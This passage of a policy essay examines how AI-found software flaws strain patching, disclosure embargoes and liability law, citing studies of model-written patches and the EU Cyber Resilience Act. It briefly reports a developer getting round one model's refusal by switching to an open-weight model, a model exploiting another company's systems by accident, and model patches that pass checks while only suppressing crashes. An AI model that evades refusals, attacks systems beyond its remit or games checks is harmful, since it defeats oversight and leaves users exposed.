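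Other companies' releases have grown too. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. According to figures from spring 2026 in Stenberg's slides, Google fixed 127 security flaws in Chrome, up from 30, and Apple fixed at least 52, up from 20.

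For these companies, repair seems to have sped up along with discovery, as in the third row of the table. That covers only the time until a patch is released. Their customers then have to test and install several times as many patches, and a customer that used to install them a few weeks late could easily fall further behind.

### Patches written by models

If models could write reliable fixes, repair might speed up everywhere. The most detailed test is 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which its researchers call FLAWED, for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". They chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome, that took changes in several places to fix. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*,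 that they chose only flaws less than two months old so that the models wouldn't have seen the answers in training.

The researchers gave each flaw to two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. They tested three working environments and nine sets of instructions, running each combination 20 times, which produced 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in all. They discarded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix.

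Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0 percent fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1 percent fixed it but changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, most of these failures left the original flaw exploitable, and about 4.5 percent of all patches introduced a new vulnerability.

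The share of clean fixes rose to only 31 percent when the instructions contained nothing but correct facts about the flaw and the right repair. It fell to 15 percent when the instructions were wrong about the cause or the repair. That drop is a problem for maintainers who paste an unchecked AI report into another model and ask for a patch. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw blocked the known route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place.

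Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) found much better results on more ordinary flaws. The team, based at Georgia Tech, tested ten combinations of models and coding tools on 63 crashes from a US government competition. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After each attempt, software compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests, replayed the input that had caused the crash and showed the agent any errors. The best combinations repaired about 45 of the 63 correctly, or 71 percent, compared with 33 for an older Claude model in 2025.

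The team also read all 630 patches by hand. Depending on the combination, 20 to 40 percent of the patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. Most often, the patch changed the program's normal behavior. Many others suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, for example by enlarging a memory buffer when the real mistake was in a length calculation.

The two studies tested repair under different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other. 1Password chose six difficult repairs and mostly used default settings, and critics told the company that these constraints may have held the models back. Team Atlanta used flaws that people had planted for a competition, each with a crash that the agent could replay. Both tested models that are no longer the strongest, and the improvement from 2025 to early 2026 suggests that newer ones would do better.

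Checking patches is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. 1Password paid between $2 and $3 per attempt, so a clean patch for one of its difficult flaws cost very roughly $10, but someone had to pick it out from about three bad ones. Anthropic advised 1Password to judge patches by running them instead of only reading them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers. Team Atlanta also had some success letting a model choose among patches from several agents, and three candidates worked best on average.

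Willison describes a careful audit of Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data. He and Alex Garcia had three leading models look for flaws, then spent almost a week on the repairs. For most flaws, one person produced a test that exposed the problem and the other produced the fix, so both looked at it. Models did a lot of the work, but the two spent the week largely on tasks that need human judgement, and Stenberg says curl's time goes to such tasks too. A model that writes patches instantly would therefore raise r by much less than tenfold.

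### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

Finders and maintainers usually agree to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. Two flaws in PHP show how fragile embargoes have become. The security company Wiz discovered the first on 19 August 2026 with the help of models from Google and OpenAI, and reported it on 24 August. The PHP project acknowledged the report four weeks later and planned a release for 22 October, according to timelines that Willison collected.

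On 20 October the flaws' CVE numbers appeared on online forums, without technical details. The project announced the release publicly and moved it forward by a day. Calif, another security firm that had reported the flaws, then mistakenly published a video of its exploit at work. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread, and exploits were circulating on the last day of the 57-day embargo, before the patched version came out.

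Sometimes a much smaller clue is enough to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his website received probes for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion. He concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code. Writing and releasing a fix for such a flaw normally takes days or weeks. Madhavapeddy is also the developer in Schneier's account whose agents needed only a rough idea of the problem. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one company's safeguards did not stop him.

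Embargoes also fail to keep a flaw secret if other people have already found it. Tarreau, quoted by Willison, said in April that the Linux security list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. In a mailing-list discussion that month, Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that their private process was "bursting at the seams". Bachmeyer (2026) argued in the same discussion that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found by language models and repair them in public, because several groups had reported one flaw during its embargo and an attacker might have found it too.

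The race model gives a way to judge this proposal. Let attackers find the flaw at rate a during an embargo and at a higher rate b once the repair is public. Let the repair proceed at rate r in secret and at rate s in public. The embargo gives the better odds if r / (a + r) is greater than s / (b + s), which simplifies to

b / a > s / r

So secrecy is worthwhile if publicity would speed up attackers by a larger factor than it speeds up the repair. For example, if working in public makes the repair three times faster but attackers a hundred times faster, the embargo is better. Bachmeyer is right that cheap models raise a, which weakens the case for secrecy. But if probes can begin within ten minutes of a public patch, b is enormous. A short embargo therefore looks better than none, except where attackers probably have the flaw already. The most avoidable part of PHP's delay looks like the four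 weeks without an acknowledgement.

### How quickly attacks follow

A few very early attacks can pull the mean time-to-exploit below zero even when most attacks come after the patch, so Mandiant's mean of minus seven days does not necessarily show that patches usually arrive too late. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would also be minus seven days, but installing patches promptly would protect users against attacks on nine of the ten flaws.

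Broader data suggest that this is closer to the usual pattern. VulnCheck identified 495 vulnerabilities with a first confirmed exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). That number was equal to 1.4 percent of newly catalogued vulnerabilities, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier. About 116 of the 495 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were published, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). This is the closest figure in the data to a count of exploited zero-days, and its share of the total fell to 23 percent from 29 percent in 2025.

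Other attacks are coming sooner, as VulnCheck's median time from publication to confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. About 200 vulnerabilities were attacked within 31 days of publication, a number VulnCheck describes as steady despite the rapid growth in published flaws. A defender who patches within a month would therefore still have been in time for more than half of the 495, but one who takes three months would have been too late for many.

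Many organisations patch too slowly. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that the security company Qualys tracked 52 vulnerabilities for which attackers had working exploits, and found that organisations fixed 88 percent of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. Attackers had exploits for about half of them before any patch existed. These were flaws that attackers had chosen to use, so the figures are weak evidence about the average vulnerability. Attackers also have more published material to start from, as Rapid7 (2026), which sells security software, counted 76 percent more public demonstration exploits in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before.

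Evidence that attackers exploit flaws found by models is still thin. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities it knew people had found with AI tools. That is 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for vulnerabilities in general. But well-meaning researchers found and published most of these flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw with a model has no reason to credit the model, so the count is almost no help in estimating how often attackers find flaws this way. The count also ends in June, only a few months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

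Calif, a skilled security team, used AI to find a flaw in the messaging app WeChat and wrote a working exploit in about two days. A week later it had a demonstration worm that could spread from phone to phone through calls, even if nobody answered. Calif says this would once have taken a larger team months.

AI models have also attacked companies by accident. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems, because a contractor had mistakenly connected a security test to the internet. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during tests in May, but it guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found in public code in the other two. Models, too, seem to use an easier method than exploiting a new flaw when one is available.

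By September, Schneier (2026) was writing in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"* that the time to patch had shrunk to "immediately", because models can derive exploits from an update as soon as it appears. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 support this for only a minority of vulnerabilities. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, so a company that wants to be safe has to patch all of its exposed systems quickly.

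### Devices that never get the fix

For equipment that nobody updates, r is zero, so the fix has no chance of coming first. Faster searching by attackers only makes an attack possible sooner. *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat*, an essay written after the announcement of Mythos Preview, calls the hundreds of millions of devices with embedded software "the elephant in the room". There is no reliable count of how many of them will never receive another update.

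Software can remain exposed for years after a fix is readily available. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java component, became public in December 2021 and was widely publicised, yet Orca Security found in a 2026 report that 46 percent of organisations were still exposed to it. Orca sells tools that detect such problems, and its figure may include organisations with only one forgotten vulnerable system, although an attacker may not need more than one.

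Models can also make an old, unrepaired flaw easier to exploit. Schneier reports that a researcher gave a coding agent a paper on a flaw in ballot scanners used in 21 US states. Makers and officials had known about the flaw for nearly four years. The researcher used the agent and only public information to recover the order of ballots and analyse voters' behaviour in Georgia's May 2026 primary, without touching a voting machine.

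Rescorla's old doubt about publishing flaws applies most strongly to equipment that its owners cannot patch. They can only disconnect it, restrict what it can communicate with, or replace it.

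## Whether makers should be liable for flaws a cheap scan would have found

When a fix arrives late or not at all, the customer usually bears the loss. A court or legislature could shift that loss to the maker if the maker could have found the flaw cheaply before selling the product. The natural starting point is negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by taking too little care.

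### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much care is enough comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 men from a tug in New York harbour threw off a line between two rows of moored barges, and one row drifted away. The barge *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the injury, L. An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if

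B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, and the ruling was narrow. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was a good excuse, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Suppose a small maker's product contains flaws that will cost its customers $20,000 on average. A manual audit that would prevent this loss costs $150,000, so the maker isn't negligent if it skips the audit. If a $5,000 scan with a language model would prevent the same loss, skipping it is negligent. But the scan prevents the loss only if the maker fixes the flaws it finds. If triage and repair add $30,000, the total cost rises to $35,000 and the maker again has no duty to scan.

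The answer can change once more if a few flaws cause most of the harm. Suppose the $30,000 consists of $6,000 for triage and $1,000 for each of 24 repairs, and four of the flaws account for $18,000 of the expected loss. The scan, the triage and those four repairs together cost $15,000, less than the loss they prevent. The maker therefore owes its customers those steps, but not the other 20 repairs, which would cost $20,000 and prevent only $2,000 of loss.

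Leaving triage and repair out of B would be a serious mistake in 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) and Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* both place the bottleneck there and no longer in discovery. L grows with the number of users, while the cost of a scan depends mostly on the amount of code. If the small maker had a thousand times as many customers, the expected loss would be $20 million, far more than the cost of even the $150,000 audit.

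Nobody knows P or L this precisely for real software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also objects that the formula is too utilitarian, and that AI developers will claim to foresee the benefits of their products but not the harms. Still, the formula shows which facts a court would need, even if the court could only estimate them.

### The tugs without radios

A maker might answer that hardly anyone in its trade scans code with AI. Hand dealt with a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day and lost a barge each. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, and four other tows had already taken shelter after an earlier, milder forecast. The two tugs missed the broadcasts because their only radios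 were the masters' own and weren't working.

Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. The court nevertheless held the tugs unseaworthy, because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable and gave great protection. Hand wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added that there was no settled custom here, since "some had them, some did not". The court therefore did not have to overrule a universal custom, although Hand made clear that it could have.

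The comparison with scanning is close because scans are cheap and makers such as Mozilla already use them. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI developers who have safety logs and don't act on them. The law firm Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) warns that companies may struggle to defend themselves by calling AI-enabled attacks novel, since industry and governments have widely publicised the danger.

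However, the court also checked that a radio would have made a difference. One of the masters testified that he would have gone into port if he had received a report like the evening forecast. A customer suing a software maker would have to show that a reasonable scan would have found this particular flaw, and that the fix would have arrived before the attack. Two scans of the same code can find different flaws, whereas every radio picks up the same forecast. A lawyer could truthfully say that the run that found the old OpenBSD crash cost $50, but the court would have to ask whether a careful maker would have paid nearly $20,000 for all thousand runs.

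A scan done only for show would also be a weak defence. The barges in *The T.J. Hooper* were also unseaworthy, partly because their pumps failed, and the court was unimpressed by the owner's "perfunctory" inspections. A maker who runs a model but never reads the results is in a similar position.

English law gives more weight to custom, at least for professionals. Under the *Bolam* rule, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also discusses, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. The rule could protect makers who don't scan while scanning is rare, but it would protect them less as scanning became common. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about professional standards in general. It also describes two financial regulation cases, against the Australian companies Westpac and Crown, in which the lack of adequate automated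 monitoring was itself the breach.

### Why makers rarely pay today

In the United States, a maker who clearly failed Hand's test would still usually owe nothing. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, explains that courts have let cases go ahead where faulty code caused physical injury, such as when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. But most software failures cause only financial harm, and the economic loss rule generally bars people from suing over carelessness unless it injured them or damaged their property. The rule varies by state. Makers also disclaim liability in their licences, and courts routinely enforce those terms even when the customer had no chance to negotiate.

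So without new legislation, finding that makers should have scanned their software would change little. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created, proposed making companies liable for attacks that exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities. The Biden administration called for software liability in 2023, but Congress has not enacted either proposal.

### The case for making them pay

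Jim Dempsey, a lawyer who has written much of the recent case for liability, argues in The Record that makers should be liable for known flaws and also for undiscovered ones that sensible programming would have prevented. He compares this to car companies' liability for such failures in their vehicles. He argued for liability again in Lawfare in February 2025, although he expected the administration at the time to be instinctively hostile to it.

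In *The end of cybersecurity?*, Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, makes the economic argument. She says that makers find it cheaper and faster to leave the costs of insecurity to their customers, and that replacing decades-old code used to be too expensive to make business sense. AI is now making such work affordable. On this view, cheap tools weaken makers' best excuse, that secure software cost too much. Zero Day Clock's *Call to Action* quotes Schneier as saying that no industry in 150 years has improved safety or security until governments forced it to.

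Cheap scans also make it harder for a maker to claim it did not know about a flaw. In the 2026 newsletter essay *Cybersecurity's Original Sin (Standalone)*, vtrandy argues that a maker can no longer credibly vouch for its product's security without using the available scanning tools. This matters for companies that sell to the US government, which can face fraud claims over false statements about security. These claims had led to six cybersecurity settlements by the end of 2025, but no court had ruled on the substance of such a claim.

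These arguments are strongest for profitable companies with many customers, since they can spread the cost of scans and repairs across those customers. Anderson's cash-machine example suggests that making the party able to prevent a loss pay for it can work. But neither that example nor the price of a scan shows how large the liability should be or who should be able to claim.

### Ruinous claims, small makers and volunteers

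Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that ordinary liability could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt", and notes that the standard of care for developers is hard to define. The trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Adobe, has said that liability would distract companies from work more valuable than fixing vulnerabilities. BSA's members would be the defendants, but people outside the industry are also concerned about the size of claims.

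Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, argues that one mistake could bankrupt even a large maker. Every customer has the same code, so a flaw can harm them all at once, and financial losses then spread to people who never used the product. Musser adds that a few companies dominate many software markets, so bankrupting one could leave its customers less secure.

A limit on damages is hard to design. The Solarium proposal would have capped liability at 15 percent of the maker's annual revenue, but it didn't specify whether the cap applied to each claimant or to all of them together. If it applied to each, and 425 large companies all claimed the maximum, the total would be about 64 times the maker's annual revenue. If all claimants shared one cap, the first to win could take the full amount, so everyone would rush to court. Musser suggests letting a maker combine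 the claims in one compulsory class action, in which a court divides a fixed share of the maker's profits among all the victims.

Holding makers liable only for vulnerabilities could also make software worse. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, but no attacker was involved. Musser points out that most proposals would exempt CrowdStrike from liability but expose the small Ukrainian firm whose accounting software state-backed hackers used to spread the NotPetya attack in 2017. Such rules would give makers a reason to rush out untested patches for minor vulnerabilities, since they would not be liable for an outage caused by a bad patch. This danger has grown now that makers receive more reports than they can handle and can have a model write the fixes.

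Under the Hand formula, the maker of a product with few users owes less care, because the product causes less harm. This helps small makers somewhat, but the costs of defending a lawsuit and documenting compliance don't fall in proportion to the number of users. A large company can employ people to do both.

Few people want to apply the formula literally to open-source volunteers. It would require a great deal of them, because a flaw in a program such as curl could do enormous harm, yet they earn little or nothing from its users. The US strategy of 2023, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem*, placed responsibility on those most able to prevent harm, and expressly not on the open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. The companies selling those products would have to scan the components instead. They might then pay for repairs,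 or they might just send volunteers thousands more reports. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) already includes advice for maintainers on handling AI-generated reports without being overwhelmed.

Musser proposes treating software development more like law or medicine, where negligent professionals answer mainly to their clients. A maker would owe a duty of care only to people who have a contract with it or a relationship close to one. This would protect volunteers, who have no such contracts, and prevent claims from spreading without limit. But shoppers whose data leaked through a shop's payment software would probably have no claim against the software's maker, even though they could not have prevented the leak.

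### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects makers from lawsuits if they follow set practices, even if an attacker later finds a flaw. Dempsey combines a safe harbour with liability. In the version Musser describes, a maker would automatically be liable for specified bad practices and protected if it followed a secure development process. Ordinary product liability would cover other cases. Every version faces the difficulty that Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, summarises as "How buggy is too buggy?"

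R Street's *Software liability* describes a failed New Jersey bill that would have shielded companies that suffered data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conformed to industry standards. Utah, Connecticut and Ohio passed similar laws. Pugh, who helped write the New Jersey bill, thinks such a law could be a model for one covering software makers.

A minimum standard appeals to small makers because they can know in advance what the law requires, but they may then do only that. The vtrandy essay reports a good-faith worry among security engineers that customers will be persuaded that meeting a minimum standard is the same as being secure. Vendors shopped for easy evaluators under the Common Criteria, which suggests that the worry is justified. The essay replies that regulators can update the standard and makers can exceed it. That is true, but a maker that is already immune gains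 nothing in court by exceeding the standard.

Musser also points out that if every company always qualifies for the safe harbour, its requirements are probably too weak to improve security much, and that if some don't, the law still has to set what those companies owe.

A safe harbour for makers that scan their software would work better if it depended on what they did with the results. Running a scan is cheap and easy to document, so a maker could qualify without fixing any serious flaws. A requirement to confirm and repair serious findings within a set time would be harder to meet with paperwork alone, though makers would still have an incentive to rate their own flaws as minor.

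### When looking makes a maker worse off

Holding makers liable only for flaws they know about can discourage them from looking. A scan produces a list of suspected vulnerabilities, perhaps thousands, that a customer's lawyer will ask to see, and a maker can avoid having such a list by never scanning.

Suppose a product contains 40 flaws, each costing customers $2,000 on average. A $5,000 scan finds 30 of them. Confirming and fixing a flaw costs $1,000, and the team has time to fix only 20 before release. Scanning and fixing cost the maker $25,000 and cut customers' expected loss from $80,000 to $40,000, so the maker and customers combined are better off. The table gives the maker's own expected cost, including damages.

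| Flaws the maker must pay for | Without a scan | With a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws only | $0 | $45,000 |
| Known flaws and those a scan would have found | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| All flaws | $80,000 | $65,000 |
| Known flaws only, except those its own scan found | $0 | $25,000 |
| Flaws a scan would have found, but only if it did not scan | $60,000 | $25,000 |

Under the first rule, the maker saves $45,000 by staying ignorant. Of this, $20,000 is expected damages for the ten flaws it would have found but not had time to fix. The Solarium Commission's proposal has this weakness, as does any other rule that depends only on what the maker actually knew.

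The second rule uses constructive knowledge, which means that the law treats people as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, so makers gain no advantage from ignorance. But courts have to decide what a reasonable scan would have found, and hindsight could bias that decision. Years later, an expert could run a much better model on the old code, tell it where to look and report that it found the flaw in minutes. A fair test would use a model that was available before the attack, give it no hints and run it several times, since a single success could be luck.

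Strict liability, the third rule, makes the maker pay for harm from a flaw whether or not the maker was careless. Courts don't have to reconstruct a scan, but the maker also has to pay for harm from the ten flaws the scan missed, which makes the problem of ruinous claims worse.

The fourth rule protects self-audits by preventing customers from using the maker's own findings against it. This removes the penalty for looking for flaws, but the maker still saves $25,000 by not scanning. The last rule adds a duty to scan and gives the strongest incentive in the table. But customers harmed by the ten known flaws get nothing, and the maker has no legal reason to fix those flaws or even the first 20.

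A time limit on protection would help with this. The US Environmental Protection Agency has long reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. A similar rule for software could protect a finding for perhaps 90 days while the maker repairs the flaw, and then treat it like any other known flaw. The maker would have to tell a regulator or its customers enough to prove when the period began, without telling attackers where the flaw is. US law already gives companies some protection when they share information about threats, although AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* discusses whether they should keep it.

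Treating commercial makers as knowing what a cheap scan would have found (constructive knowledge), combined with short-lived legal protection, looks better than either measure alone. The case for the combination gets stronger as scans get cheaper, because outsiders can scan a product that its maker chose not to examine. If liability depended on what the maker actually knew, a maker could avoid it by not scanning, while its customers remained exposed to attack.

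### Rules that name a scan

The simplest duty would be to run an AI scan before each release. If a regulator had required scans with Opus 4.6 in March 2026, a browser maker could have complied and still shipped hundreds of flaws like those Mythos Preview found in Firefox soon afterwards.

A duty to use the best model would have had the opposite problem, because most makers could not have met it. According to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in April. For everyone else it wasn't an available device in Hand's sense. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, but it passed some security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, as TechInformed's *Anthropic’s Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* explains. Days later, US export controls led Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 temporarily, according to the Atlantic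 Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). A maker with a release planned for that week could not have complied.

Naming the model would also leave out much of what determines the result. A maker could comply by running the required model once, on a tiny budget, without letting it compile or test the program. The 2023 strategy tried to avoid such gaps by calling for its safe harbour to evolve to include new tools for finding vulnerabilities. Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* objected that this amounts to the government telling people how to write software.

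Negligence law adapts without new legislation, because a court can ask what was available and affordable at the time. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier expects automatically finding and fixing flaws to become a normal part of development. If it does, even a court that defers to industry custom would come to expect it. The disadvantage is that a maker learns exactly what the standard was only after somebody has sued.

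Courts would also have to decide when the duty to scan ends. Software makers can update products they have already sold, so the duty might not end at release. If a new model makes rescanning cheap, a maker could have a duty under the Hand formula to rescan a five-year-old product that is still widely used, but probably not one with only a few dozen users left.

The Record mentions an alternative that would go out of date more slowly. Lawmakers could set a deadline for adopting practices that eliminate entire categories of vulnerability, and make companies liable if they miss it. A memory-safe language, for example, prevents most memory errors regardless of which AI model is best at finding bugs. But rewriting old code in such a language costs far more than scanning it, and doesn't remove other kinds of flaw.

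### Incentives to go beyond scanning

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most after a maker has scanned. Suppose a maker has scanned its product and fixed everything a court would expect, but the remaining flaws will cost customers $40,000 on average. A $25,000 redesign would prevent $30,000 of that loss. Under strict liability the maker would redesign, because doing so would save it $5,000. Under negligence it already owes nothing for the remaining flaws, so it has no financial reason to spend the $25,000.

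Under the Hand formula, a court should in theory also find a maker negligent for skipping a redesign that costs less than the harm it would prevent. But the customer would have to think of the redesign, estimate its cost and prove that it would have worked, while the maker has most of the information. A skipped scan is much easier to prove, so a negligence rule could push makers to scan and then stop, even when a safer design would be worth the money. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the maker, which knows its own code best. It also gives the maker a reason to drop risky old features that hardly anyone uses, a choice that courts rarely examine in negligence cases.

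In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate standard for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. The same question applies to software flaws, because scanning can't eliminate the risk from them. Under negligence, customers would keep bearing whatever loss remains.

Strict liability works only if the maker can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 million has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, but the company can lose at most $1 million, so its expected payment is $10,000 and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would have reason to demand better security. According to the vtrandy essay, insurers made precautions such as multi-factor login a condition of cover after heavy ransomware losses between 2020 and 2022.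 But Musser doubts that insurers could fully cover the largest software failures.

Customers also need a reason to install fixes. If the maker paid for every loss, a customer could leave a patch uninstalled for months at the maker's expense. In Hand's barge case, the owner recovered only two thirds of the loss from the sinking because its own attendant was missing. A strict rule could likewise reduce damages for a customer that ignored an available fix.

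## What the rules in force require and reward

Strict liability for software flaws begins in the European Union on 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to have new product liability laws in place. A second EU law already requires companies to report attacks on their products, and from December 2027 it will also require them to test and repair those products. The United States, by contrast, has dropped its main security requirement for companies that sell software to the government.

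### The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, from baby monitors to operating systems, but not cars or medical devices, which have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, and subject to the maker's own risk assessment, nobody may put a covered product on the market if it has "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it "under practical operational conditions". Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

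The Act doesn't define "known". *CRA Known Exploitable Vulnerabilities at Launch FAQ* (2026), by Sorena AI, which sells compliance software, summarises the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026. Under the draft, a flaw is known if it is in a public database, if a researcher has reported it privately, or if the maker has found it in its own testing. The final guidance, which followed in July, isn't binding, but Jones Day expects regulators to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

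A scan shortly before launch can therefore stop a sale that would have been lawful without it. This seems to penalize makers for looking, but the Act doesn't let them avoid looking either. They must identify and document the vulnerabilities in their products and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews". The Act is deliberately technology-neutral and names no tool, so the duty depends on what counts as effective. After Mozilla's 271 flaws, a browser maker that still relied on fuzzing alone in 2028 would have trouble defending that choice, though a maker of simple thermostats might be able to.

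Unconfirmed candidate reports don't automatically block a launch. Under the draft guidance, the maker has a limited time to check whether a reported flaw is real and affects its product, but should investigate promptly. A maker with thousands of these reports therefore has to pay for triage before the launch date.

Better models can also make a flaw exploitable without any change to the code. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting known Firefox flaws, at least with the browser's sandbox off. According to Sorena AI, a maker may take existing protections into account when assessing a flaw. So a flaw behind a good sandbox could still be lawful to ship, but the maker would have to repeat the assessment as models improve.

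### Five years of repairs

After the sale, the maker must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and normally provide security updates free of charge. The period of support must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and last at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A maker that has released a substantially new version of its software needs to fix only that version, provided users of older versions can switch to it without paying for the upgrade or for new equipment.

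For new devices, this addresses the worst case, in which attackers can exploit a flaw that never gets fixed. It does little for the hundreds of millions of devices already in use, because products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from everything except the reporting duties, unless somebody substantially modifies them later.

Makers are also responsible for the open-source components in their products. A maker that identifies a vulnerability in one must tell whoever maintains it, deal with the flaw in its own product and share the code of any fix it has written. Maintainers have been asking for fixes, so the duty to share them should help, but the duty to report could make their queues longer. Suppose 300 companies ship the same library and scan it with the same model. Each company that confirms a flaw must report it, and the Act has no exception for flaws already reported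 by others.

The Act does not cover volunteers who contribute code to other people's open-source projects, or open-source software that nobody monetises. It also defines a category between these and commercial makers, "open-source software stewards", which are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to projects intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy that encourages good handling of vulnerabilities and must cooperate with regulators, but regulators cannot fine it for any breach. These light requirements are sensible, but they bring stewards no money for repairs.

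### Reporting attacks within a day

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Makers report through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The maker must also tell affected users. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's final guidance is that the duty to report continues after a product's support period ends.

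ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stewards alongside makers, but the article that extends reporting to stewards takes effect only in December 2027. Under the Act's wording, stewards therefore appear to have another year.

Makers must report a flaw only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it, so finding one with a scan isn't enough. This would have excluded Calif's demonstration worm for WeChat and nearly all of the AI-found vulnerabilities that VulnCheck tracked. Makers may report other flaws voluntarily, and doing so does not in itself increase their liability. This is a modest version of the legal protection for self-audits discussed earlier, because makers can still be liable for the flaw itself.

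The 72-hour notice describes the general nature of the vulnerability, often before a fix exists, and normally goes to the authorities of every member state where the product is on sale. Sharing it this widely is more dangerous now that AI agents can find a flaw from a rough description. At least one attacker already knows about the flaw, but a leak could reveal it to hundreds more. National authorities can delay passing on a notice for security reasons, and they will probably need to do so more often than legislators expected in 2024.

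### Liability without fault

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes, its developer as a manufacturer. A customer has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Januschewsky, an Austrian who is about to release an app, compares a developer's new position to a kettle manufacturer's in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

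The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but each country has to write it into national law. On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so Austrian customers would have to rely mainly on the old law until parliament acts.

The liability is strict but narrow. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If an attacker used the photo viewer's flaw to wipe a family's only copies of its pictures, the family could claim, and the old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. If the attacker posted the pictures online instead, the family would have no claim under the directive alone, because it covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its disclosure. A professional photographer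 who lost an archive could not claim under it either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover money a customer loses. Most of the cost of ransomware falls on businesses, so the directive doesn't cover it.

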